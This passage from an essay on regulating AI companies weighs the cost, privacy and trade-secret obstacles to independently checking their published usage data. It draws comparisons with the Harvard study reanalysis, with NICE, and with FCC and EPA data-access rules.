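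A basic check costs little, although a regulator would have to employ people who can do it. AI companies delete many conversations after a fixed period, so they would also have to preserve a sample when they publish research. A full check on business customers would cost more because someone would have to ask those customers what they did with their staff.

Privacy is a harder objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names does not reliably hide who they are. In the reanalysis of the Harvard study, Krewski's team checked questionnaires and death certificates without releasing them. A regulator could similarly send a team to work on the company's premises and let it take away only totals. But unlike the Harvard participants, most ChatGPT and Claude users have not volunteered for research, so the law would have to say who may read their messages and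 punish anyone who leaked them.

Companies will object most strongly that the data are trade secrets. A table of what business customers do with Claude would help OpenAI decide which markets to enter. Regulators can keep such a table confidential, as NICE does with drug discounts, but the public must then trust the regulator's account of it.

A regulator could avoid some of these fights by relying only on company estimates that its own staff, or a team it appoints, can rerun. The Federal Communications Commission did something like this when it rejected telephone cost data that other parties could not inspect. Such a rule needs careful wording. In January 2021 the EPA adopted one that gave less weight to health studies whose underlying data outsiders could not obtain. That rule would have counted against the Harvard study, even after the reanalysis had confirmed the study's findings. A federal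 court threw out the rule within weeks.
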